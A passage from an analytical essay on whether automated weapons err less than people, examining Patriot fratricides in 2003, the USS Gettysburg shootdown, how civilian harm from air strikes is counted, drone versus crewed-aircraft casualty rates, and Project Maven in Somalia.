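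The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so his order removed the one thing preventing a launch. The system fired seconds later. White radioed that he had seen two missiles, and he died six seconds after that.

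Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. CNA says it misclassified one of the jets as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a track with no object behind it, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, it found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, better software for telling jets from missiles would not have saved White, who was flying near a false track.

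Investigators also disagreed about blame. CNA faults the operator for not examining the track before giving the order. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not destroying the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Sorting the errors

| | Machine | People at the time | Organisation |
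|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Software classed a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile; the jet's transponder failed without warning | Crew accepted the classification and fired at once | Set over-broad criteria; deployed the battery without full communications or Mode 1 codes |
| F-16 | Radar locked on to a friendly aircraft | Crew reportedly away from the controls; pilot took the battery for an enemy's | Gave aircraft and batteries no reliable shared picture of the sky |
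| F/A-18 | Software displayed a ballistic missile where there was none | Officer ordered launchers to ready without checking the track | Set no return corridors for aircraft; used a standby procedure in which "ready" meant "fire" |

The boundaries between these columns are debatable. In the Tornado case, the software correctly applied the criteria people had given it, so one could call the whole error organisational. That is the useful view for engineers trying to prevent the next accident. But a comparison of error rates has to count the error against the automated system, because an army that buys the system also gets its settings. A soldier's error rate likewise includes the effects of poor training.

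People also had chances to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown through organisational choices long before the launch. CNA lists several of these choices, including the decision to put the batteries in the Karbala Gap, the lack of return corridors, and the failure to consult higher headquarters, which might have had a better view of the air traffic. Lewis uses them to argue that human control covers much more than the moment of firing.

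The shootdowns were joint errors of software and crew, so they don't show how often the software was wrong by itself. Crews may have rejected other false classifications, or the software may have corrected them before anyone fired. The published investigations don't count either kind of case.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties, or two in eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were fratricides. Hawley records that the Army considered this rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the error rate per sortie was about 0.005 percent.

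Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because enemy missiles were extremely rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With a base rate that low, even a tiny chance of error per friendly aircraft can produce a large share of wrong shots. A simple formula gives that share:

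share of engagements that are false = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + T × q)

Here F is the number of friendly sorties, and p is the chance that a battery fires at a friendly aircraft during a sortie. T is the number of enemy missiles that threaten a defended area, and q is the chance that a battery fires at such a missile. In 2003 F was 41,000 and p was 2 in 41,000, so F × p was 2. T was 9, and q was 1 because the batteries engaged all nine missiles. The share is 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18 percent.

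If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, the errors would have been only 0.2 percent of engagements. With nine missiles, Patriot could have made only about one error per 450,000 sorties for errors to be 1 percent of engagements. The 18 percent figure therefore describes the weapon in one particular war, and would be a poor forecast for a war with heavy missile attacks or few friendly aircraft.

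The 0.005 percent figure needs just as much care, because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery. If only a tenth of them did, the rate among aircraft at risk was 2 in 4,100, or about 0.05 percent. Other aircraft passed several batteries on one flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that with some 60 batteries deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which would put the chance of error per observation at around one in a million or lower. A manufacturer and a critic could therefore truthfully quote rates as different as one in a million and 18 percent.

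Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson) for 2 errors in 11 runs from about 5 to 48 percent. That range is valid only if the engagements were independent, which is doubtful for units with the same software and training.

The 18 percent is a share of engagements, so we also can't usefully compare it with the 17 percent of American casualties that friendly fire caused in the same war.

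### Warnings before the war

The Army had reason to expect these errors. In the 1988 Green Flag exercise, with radio and identification friend or foe (IFF) signals jammed, Patriot batteries "fired" half the time when friendly jets strayed into their zones, according to a study by a retired Marine officer that UPI cited. With IFF working, the rate dropped to 6 percent. A 1993 test in crowded airspace produced so much simulated fratricide that the National Research Council called the results "disturbing".

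One set of simulations suggested that if Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide would fall by 86 percent and no additional enemy aircraft would get through. In the simulations, friendly aircraft that left their planned paths within range of a Patriot did so for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. The result depended on the simulated enemies behaving differently from friends, and waiting would help little against ballistic missiles, which don't leave crews that much time.

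Hawley's 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory found that a series of operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later versions, and operator training and written procedures did not cover it. Programme managers tended to dismiss problems with crew performance as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were not fixed. Crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

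Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged that belief. Just after the war, the Pentagon claimed that Patriots had shot down 41 of the 42 Scud missiles they engaged, according to UPI, but a year later congressional auditors put the rate closer to 9 percent. By then, Hawley writes, the Army had become complacent. It went on to use less experienced crews, train them less, and teach them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

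Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, and he clearly feels that events proved him right. But the British board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate had noticed the same problem. The general described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

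### The Defense Science Board's verdict

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. They were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but the board thought their short range made them a fairly demanding test.

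On the fratricides, the board criticised Mode 4 most sharply, saying it had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that the major air-defence systems did not share and combine their data as people tended to assume, so a battery "can be very much alone".

Finally, the board criticized how the Army operated Patriot. The largely automatic procedures, and crews who trusted the software, would have suited a war of heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It did not propose a return to manual operation, and it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time.

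### What changed, and what did not

The quickest reform came after White's death, when the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each engagement, and there is rarely time to get it when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to fire. The Army also added supervision of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

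Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a later Army manual that lets crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews typically still use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This rule would not by itself have saved either aircraft, because it applies only after the software has classed an object as an aircraft. In 2003 the software classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and displayed a ballistic missile near White's jet. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war anyway, and Central Command said no Iraqi aircraft took off.

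Tests suggest that training and software changes have helped less than the Army hoped. In a 2006 trial of software written partly to correct the faults of 2003, Hawley's team saw fratricides and the conditions that lead to them "all-too-frequently". In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

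### What the case can settle

In the Patriot shootdowns, the software made mistakes and hurried people acted on them, which disproves the strong claim that automation removes the mistakes of frightened or hurried people. The shootdowns also show that a veto protects people only if the person holding it has the time, information and training to use it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army's investigators attributed part of the problem to automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments.

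But the case does not show that people would have done better, because no human-controlled Patriots faced the same missiles and air traffic as the automatic ones. Slower human control might have spared three airmen but let a ballistic missile hit a crowded base. It might also have stopped all nine missiles, since crews had more warning of some than of others.

Two episodes come close to a comparison with tighter control. In the 1991 war Patriots fired on no allied aircraft, and UPI reported that stricter rules had allowed them to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Yet crews also used automatic mode against Scuds in that war, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, so luck may have played a part. After 2 April 2003, under Air Force control, Patriots shot down no aircraft. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept, so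 we can't tell whether the restriction would have made them less effective against missiles.

The Tornado case also gives some support to Arkin's argument that a robot can hold fire because it need not protect itself. The battery's crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them. If the van had been empty, commanders could have accepted the risk of losing a radar while they waited for the track to become clearer. According to Brookings, Lewis recommends such "tactical patience" for autonomous systems. The benefit comes from the operators' distance from danger, as it does for drone pilots, and not from machine judgment. Waiting would still carry risk, since the troops the battery protects would be exposed if it lost its radar.

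### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the cruiser's carrier group, and the crew mistook the returning jet for another missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot said the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him.

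The Navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found several of the same failures as in 2003. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that should have shared aircraft positions was unreliable. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning its air strikes of 21 December. Some of the crew did not follow the identification steps that would have prevented the launch, and calls to cease fire were not heard or were ignored.

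In this case, the captain decided to fire. The investigators concluded that his decision "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their data were faulty, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data from the same type of combat system. Giving a person the final decision did not protect the aircraft. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in the combat system.

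## How civilian harm is counted

Investigators could count the Patriot's errors because each one destroyed an aircraft that somebody was expecting back, but nobody keeps a list of the people inside a house that a bomb hits. An air force knows fairly well how many bombs it has dropped. It learns how many civilians they killed only if someone investigates, and how thoroughly people investigate varies greatly from one war to another.

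### From a strike to an accepted death

In September 2015 the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State (ISIS) bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, Iraq, and killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. *The Uncounted* (2017), by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in The New York Times, follows his efforts to make the coalition admit it had killed them. His case went through each step at which a military count can omit a civilian death.

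The count starts with a strike log, which is meant to record where and when each weapon fell. When Khan and Gopal asked about the attack, a coalition press officer said the log had no entry for that date, although the coalition had posted its own video of the bombing on YouTube.

Crews and analysts also study aerial video after a strike, and this internal checking is how they identified most of the civilian deaths that the coalition acknowledged. In Razzo's case, a drone had filmed the houses for 95 minutes over three days before the strike. An informant had apparently confused the houses with a nearby building that ISIS had once occupied. The analysts saw no women or children outdoors, but women in Mosul rarely went out under ISIS, and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat, when almost everyone stayed inside. The coalition bombed the houses, believing they were an ISIS headquarters,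 and counted the four dead as ISIS.

The first official account described civilians as fighters, as at Kunar in 2011. Collateral damage is easier to notice than misidentification, because the crew may see a civilian car drive into view just before a bomb lands. Yet automatic target recognition is supposed to reduce misidentification.

An outsider's allegation can lead to a *credibility assessment*, in which staff decide whether the strike probably harmed civilians. A relative of Razzo's wrote about the bombing in the New York Times, and on 30 October 2015 the coalition's assessors found the allegation credible. But the coalition left the four deaths out of its public total for more than a year. A spokesman attributed the omission to "an administrative oversight". Razzo spoke fluent English, had American contacts and could point to the coalition's own video, while most bereaved families in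 Mosul had none of these advantages.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the more formal version of these steps that the US military now uses. ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) Staff look for a date, a time, a place and a US operation that could have caused the harm. If they find no such operation, they may recommend going no further. Otherwise, people who took no direct part in the attack weigh the evidence and accept that US forces caused the harm if they find this "more likely than not".

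That standard of proof is reasonable, but it can only be applied to the evidence on hand, and the military has seldom collected much evidence at strike sites. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined 1,311 credibility assessments from the war against ISIS. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed people present during the strike in two, according to a summary of the findings in *Seeing War's Victims* (Consistent Life Network, 2022). Full investigations go only a little further. *In Search of Answers* (Center for Civilians in Conflict) analysed 228 full investigations, of which only 16 percent included a site inspection, The Intercept (2020) reported.

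Without a site visit, assessors tend to treat missing evidence as evidence that nobody died. In March 2017 US forces bombed a school near Raqqa in Syria. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) recounts that the military had no video of civilian casualties and declared the reports not credible, although video from its aircraft could not have shown people crushed inside the building. It accepted the deaths only after civilian organisations supplied evidence from the ground. The coalition's initial assessment was a list of yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" made an allegation non-credible. Assessors took any further step in only seven of the 70 case files that the monitoring group Airwars reviewed, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). Reviewers also rejected some allegations because they confused villages with similar names, according to GIJN's *How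 the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*.

### Counting from local reports

Researchers at Airwars, a non-profit based in London, start with a claim that civilians died and then look for the strike. They read local news and social media every day, including neighbourhood pages and pages that commemorate the dead. They save what they find and try to match photographs of the damage to satellite images.

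Airwars' *Methodology* explains how the group grades each incident. An incident is "confirmed" if the attacker has accepted responsibility, and "fair" if there are at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. It is "weak" if there is only one source, and "contested" if sources disagree about who attacked or whether civilians were harmed. Researchers "discount" an incident if they can show that the dead were fighters or that someone else was probably responsible.

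Sources often disagree about the number of dead, so Airwars records a range, and Iraq Body Count lists minimum and maximum deaths for each incident. If a clinic reports six dead and a local news page reports eleven, the entry would read 6 to 11. The range reflects only the disagreement among existing reports, so it is not a confidence interval, and the true number could lie outside it.

The method misses deaths where people have no internet connection, are afraid to post, or have all fled or died. It can also overcount if a source describes a dead fighter as a civilian or blames the wrong air force. Its totals usually far exceed official ones. The Conversation reported that the coalition had acknowledged at least 1,257 civilian deaths from 33,921 strikes by January 2019, while outside estimates ranged from 7,500 to 12,085. Britain claimed to have killed or injured 4,617 enemy fighters and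 admitted to killing one civilian.

### The official case against outside counts

In 2017, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com* that groups such as Airwars often rely on scant information from questionable sources and cannot make assessments as detailed as the coalition's. His staff had assessed 270 Airwars allegations and judged 258 of them non-credible. In 119 of those cases, the coalition had conducted no strike near the place, and another 60 allegations were too vague about date and location to assess. The other 79 lacked sufficient evidence or were still under assessment.

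The Pentagon's annual report argues more mildly that outside information can be valuable but may be incomplete or inaccurate, and that only the military has the operational plans and the intelligence. This is true, and it matters most when several air forces are bombing the same city. The military also has good reason to watch for propaganda, since ISIS gained from every report of dead civilians. In a journal of the US Air Force's Air University, a reply to Khan's 2021 series criticizes her for leaving out why the coalition was fighting. Those reasons bear on whether the air war was justified, but they don't change how many people it killed.

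Townsend's figures are weaker than they look. They include allegations that were too vague to check and assessments that were unfinished, and neither shows that an allegation was false. His best evidence is the 119 cases with no recorded strike nearby, but it is reliable only if the strike log is complete.

Townsend also calculated that 0.32 percent of the coalition's 51,038 engagements, or about 163, had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. The coalition grouped all its engagements into 24,160 strikes. If each of the 163 belonged to a different strike, the rate per strike was about 0.7 percent, roughly twice as high. A strike could be anything from one bomb on one vehicle to dozens of bombs on a compound, so the number of strikes is a poor measure of how many opportunities there were to harm civilians.

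### Checking strikes on the ground

In their 2017 investigation, Khan and Gopal tested the official count by visiting airstrike sites in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held. These were the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited every site they could identify, 103 in all. Because they included strikes that had killed no civilians, they could calculate how often strikes killed civilians, which they couldn't have done from a list of allegations.

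They went from house to house and used satellite images to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They excluded damage from ground fighting and demolitions. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS. They checked each reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so coalition analysts compared the 103 locations with their log. Thirty were within 50 metres of a logged strike, and the analysts classed these as "probable" coalition strikes. Six of the 30 killed at least 21 civilians in total. But the log had gaps. The nearest logged strike was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, yet a video the coalition published showed a direct hit. When Khan and Gopal included every site within 600 metres of a logged strike, they counted 65 strikes, 15 of which killed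 at least 54 civilians in total.

Khan and Gopal found that roughly one strike in five killed a civilian. That is 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data for Iraq, which listed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000, or one in 157.

The factor of 31 may be too large, because it compares strikes on built-up areas with strikes in the whole of Iraq, which would include attacks on vehicles and positions far from any houses. Bombs that fell on open ground would also have been harder to find afterwards. But other features of the sample could have lowered the rate. It left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and Gopal said in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the children of ISIS members had probably died too, but their families had fled or were in detention. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson) for 6 strikes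 in 30 is wide, from about 10 to 37 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because strikes on the same town are not independent. Even 10 percent would be about 15 times the official rate.

In the same survey, none of the 21 deaths from the "probable" coalition strikes appeared in the coalition's count, a result that doesn't depend on comparing towns with the whole country. Airwars probably missed many deaths too. In Qaiyara, where 13 airstrikes had killed 43 civilians, Khan recalled at least two certain matches with Airwars' records. Both counts seem to have been too low in these towns, though Townsend's fear that outside counts exaggerate was reasonable in principle.

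### What undercounting does to a comparison

The effect on an error rate is a matter of multiplication:

observed rate = true rate × chance that someone detects the harm

If machine-aided strikes and other strikes were equally dangerous, but investigators found 50 percent of the harmful errors after machine-aided strikes and 80 percent after the others, the machine-aided strikes would wrongly appear safer.

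| | Machine-aided strikes | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True harmful errors | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Share that investigators find | 50% | 80% |
| Errors on record | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |

The machine appears to make over a third fewer errors than people, but it makes just as many. It could make up to 160 errors, 60 percent more than people, before its record looked worse than theirs. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 strikes each by the machine and by people, the confidence intervals would be very narrow but still centered on 5 and 8 percent.

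False reports, which worried Townsend, raise the observed rate. A strict credibility test excludes most of them but also rejects more real deaths, while a lenient test accepts more of both. What matters most for a comparison is that investigators apply the same test, with the same effort, to both kinds of strike.

Civilian harm from automated weapons may be difficult to count. If software allows a headquarters to attack ten times as many targets with the same number of assessors, each strike will get a tenth of the attention. But an automated system that stored everything its sensors detected would leave a fuller record than a patrol's memory, so it might appear to make more harmful errors than people only because its errors were easier to find.

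Investigators could correct for this by visiting a random sample of strike sites on each side of the comparison, as Khan and Gopal nearly did, and estimating what share of the harm the official count had recorded. Dividing 50 recorded errors by a detection rate of 0.5 gives the true 100. Existing US figures don't allow this correction. RAND's *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* describes how the military's regional commands differ in recording and verifying civilian casualties, so a comparison of drone strikes in Somalia with jet strikes in Syria would partly measure those differences.

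### The Yemen strikes of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement for seven weeks. In its annual report, which became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepts that three air strikes that April killed 153 civilians and injured 243. A strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80, one near Saada killed 68, and one in Sanaa killed five. Human Rights Watch (2026) identifies the target near Saada as a migrant detention centre. (The Saada figure comes from the report's table, which lists 68 killed and 47 injured. The report's text reverses those numbers, but only the table's fit the total of 153 deaths.) The Pentagon had counted two civilian deaths worldwide for all of 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026).

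Official and outside figures for individual strikes are close. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 84 deaths at Ras Isa. For Sanaa, Airwars first estimated three or four deaths, fewer than the official five. The military acknowledged these deaths without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses, because the area was contested. It used intelligence, imagery and public sources, and Airwars had referred all three cases to it. So a military can reach a believable number from a distance when the harm is large and well documented.

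The totals for the campaign are further apart. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, whose figures The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, counted 208 deaths during President Trump's second term. The official total covers about 70 percent of the deaths in either count, but only three of Airwars' 30 incidents. Airwars puts the campaign at more than 1,000 strikes, so about 0.3 percent of strikes would have harmed civilians by the official count and 3 percent by Airwars'. The official record leaves out the smaller incidents, which count as much as the large ones in a rate based on errors rather than victims. The gap may narrow, since the military was still assessing 15 more incidents in Yemen in February 2026.

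Official figures included a far smaller share of civilian deaths in an earlier war. RAND found independent estimates of 490 to 1,118 civilian deaths in Syria in 2019, against an official count of 21, according to Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022). The official count was 2 to 4 percent of the independent estimates, if both cover the same strikes. The official count for Yemen, 153, was about seven times as high as Syria's, although outside counts suggest that American bombing killed fewer civilians in Yemen. If the military had adopted new targeting software between the two wars, the greater undercount in Syria would have made the software look worse than it was.

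The report also omits why the civilians died and whether software helped choose the targets, both of which are needed to compare automated weapons with people. Without knowing why the civilians died, readers can't separate harmful errors from deaths that the planners expected. The report also includes no civilian deaths from the strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats that began in 2025. Whether the people aboard were civilians is disputed, and a count that doesn't class them as civilians will leave out all of their deaths.

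### Fewer people to do the counting

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and investigate it better. By February 2025 it had mostly carried out seven of the plan's eleven objectives, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), and a shared database of civilian harm was due to start operating that October. Then officials proposed to shrink or abolish much of the programme. The defence secretary announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. The inspector general warned that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

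The Pentagon disputes part of this. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal obligations. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and that he saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an official report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The civilian protection team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fell from ten people to one. Meanwhile, the military has been using AI more in targeting. The centre has also developed an AI assistant that assesses the civilian surroundings of an operation. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce these assessments by 97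 percent, but that figure doesn't measure their accuracy.

These cuts could raise the true rate of harm, because ProPublica reported that the programme was meant to place prevention specialists in targeting teams. They also lower the chance of detecting harm, because fewer investigators remain. The observed rate, which is the product of the two, might therefore hardly change. If an army introduced targeting software in the same period, a stable observed rate would be little evidence of how the software affected civilian harm.

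In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions in the 2026 war with Iran, or about 0.007 percent. The apparent fortyfold improvement on the 0.32 percent of engagements that Townsend reported in 2017 is misleading, because Cooper was counting open investigations per munition and Townsend was counting credible reports per engagement, which can involve several munitions. Cooper also said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran since the war began.

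## Comparing drones, crewed aircraft and AI-assisted strikes

A direct test of the claim would compare similar strikes made with and without automated help, counting the harm from both with equal effort. No military seems to have published such a test. The nearest substitutes are a study of drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and a count of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after an AI system arrived there. The rest of the evidence consists of single incidents.

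### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

In May 2013 President Obama said that conventional air power and missiles were "far less precise than drones, and likely to cause more civilian casualties". Within a month the Pentagon released the summary of a study that suggested the opposite. For the study, Larry Lewis examined classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and of the civilian casualties they caused, as Ackerman reported in *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013).

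The blog Geographical Imaginations (2013) quotes the summary as stating that drones were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement". Per incident, drones caused about as many casualties as crewed aircraft. The blog asked how an incident differed from an engagement, and predicted that supporters of drones would quote the per-incident finding and critics the per-engagement finding.

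A later book more or less settles the question. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, use "engagement" for any strike and "civilian casualty incident" for an operation that harms civilians. With those meanings the two findings fit together:

casualties per engagement = incidents per engagement × casualties per incident

Drone strikes harmed civilians about ten times as often, and each harmful strike caused about the same number of civilian casualties, so civilian casualties per strike were also about ten times as high.

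The tenfold difference is in the rate per engagement, although Ackerman's opening sentence is easy to read as a claim about total harm. Drones accounted for only 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period. If their share of engagements was similar, they caused a little over a third of the harmful incidents, and crewed aircraft caused the rest.

The study tests the humanitarian argument's claim that better sensors and more precise weapons reduce harm. It does not test automation, because people flew these drones by remote control and decided when to fire. The drones had high-resolution cameras, could watch a place for hours, and carried weapons designed to limit collateral damage. If such equipment were enough to reduce harm, the drones should have caused less of it than jets.

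### Why the drones did worse

Lewis argues that the equipment was only one part of a longer process. CNA blames a complicated command structure and units that didn't share information. It adds that the drones' reputation for precision made the forces using them complacent, which led them to adopt inadequate targeting procedures. The attack at Uruzgan had most of these features.

Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who wrote an article with Lewis that drew on the study, told Ackerman that fighter pilots also had more training in avoiding civilian casualties than drone crews. Commanders wanted more drone missions, and extra training would have left crews less time to fly them. If training explains much of the gap, the military could have narrowed it without changing the aircraft.

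Geographical Imaginations suggests that the video itself was part of the problem. Drone crews sit about 18 inches from the screen and feel close to the troops they are protecting, which may lead them to see almost anything an Afghan does nearby as hostile. This is a hypothesis about one set of crews, but if it is right, a sharper picture could make some errors more likely.

The two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions. In a discussion on the blog Duck of Minerva, one reader contrasted jets called in to help troops under fire with drones hunting people whose behaviour looked suspicious. Such a difference could bias the comparison in either direction. Helping troops under fire is hurried work, so if jets did more of it, a fair comparison would make the drones look even worse. If drones more often attacked small groups in villages, some of the gap came from the targets. The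 public summary does not say whether Lewis adjusted for the type of mission.

The two groups also overlapped. Helicopters and jets often attacked targets that a drone had found and watched, as at Uruzgan a few months before the study period. If a drone crew misread the video and a helicopter then fired, a comparison by aircraft type would attribute the error to the crewed aircraft, making the measured gap too small. However, a drone can stay and film the aftermath when a jet has to leave, so the military may have noticed a larger share of the harm from drone strikes, which would make the gap too large.

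Outsiders can't settle any of this because the full study and its data were secret, and Lewis told Ackerman that he could not release the casualty figures. The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that nobody could check how Lewis had defined a civilian, done the analysis or arrived at his explanation. She still thought there was good reason to take the result seriously, since the Pentagon had little incentive to exaggerate civilian casualties. Another contributor replied that some people in the Air Force had strong reasons to make drones look worse than jets.

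Differences in missions or record-keeping would have to be large to produce all of a tenfold gap. The study is good evidence against the idea that drones are precise regardless of who uses them and how their use is organised, but much weaker evidence that drones are generally more dangerous than jets. CNA cautions that the result applied to that period and setting.

### The better record in Pakistan

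Supporters of drones also had some evidence. Avery Plaw, whom Lewis and Vavrichek quote, argued in 2012 that where civilian casualties are unavoidable they must be minimised, and that "This is what drone strikes do." The share of US drone strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians fell steeply. Lewis calculated this share from two public databases, kept by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the New America Foundation.

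| Drone strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America Foundation, counting "unknown" dead as civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–2009 | 34% | 32% |
| 2010–2013 | 13% | 14% |

The top row is less certain than the others because there were very few strikes before 2008. Still, the same general type of aircraft harmed civilians in most of its early strikes and in only about one in seven later. This supports the view that operators can use drones much more carefully than they first did. It also supports Lewis's point about process, since a weapon with a fixed error rate could not have improved that much.

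The most favourable figures depended on how researchers classified the dead. In the New America data, 32 of 370 strikes, or 9 percent, killed people confirmed as civilians. When Lewis also counted people of unknown status as civilians, which he says international law requires, the number of harmful strikes rose to 75, or 20 percent. In July 2012 CNN reported that the civilian death rate was "at or close to zero", but Lewis notes that the rate was higher than in either of the two previous years when people of unknown status were included.

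A trend among drone strikes does not show how drones compare with anything else. Lewis writes that even the improved rates in Pakistan were significantly higher than those for counterterrorism operations in Afghanistan, though he warns that the two countries may not be directly comparable.

Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations compared strikes across countries and concluded that drone strikes away from battlefields were far less precise than crewed air strikes in Iraq and Syria. For the drones, they later used official US figures, which listed 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 and between 64 and 116 noncombatant deaths. The midpoint, 90 deaths, gives 0.19 per strike. But official counts for the war in Iraq and Syria missed many civilian deaths, which would have made the crewed aircraft look more precise than they were. The targets also differed, since a strike on a trench in Syria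 puts fewer families at risk than one on a house in Pakistan.

The rules for opening fire also changed. The Obama administration began requiring "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt in drone strikes outside declared war zones. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of that policy in Pakistan, notes that scholars had drawn opposite conclusions from the same casualty data about whether the policy saved civilians. The requirement also matters in Somalia, where a later president removed it a few months before the software arrived.

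### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, uses *computer vision*, software that finds objects such as people and vehicles in images. Its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In December 2017 the US military sent it to Baledogle, a Somali air base that housed American special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, takes these details from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

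Shabibi's analysis, published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, compared alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Civilians were reported killed or injured in about 1 in 7 strikes before Maven and more than 1 in 5 after, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's version.

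| | Two years before | Two years after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians (approximate) | 9 | 31 or 32 | 3.5 |
| Share of strikes that harmed civilians | 14% | 20–21% | 1.5 |

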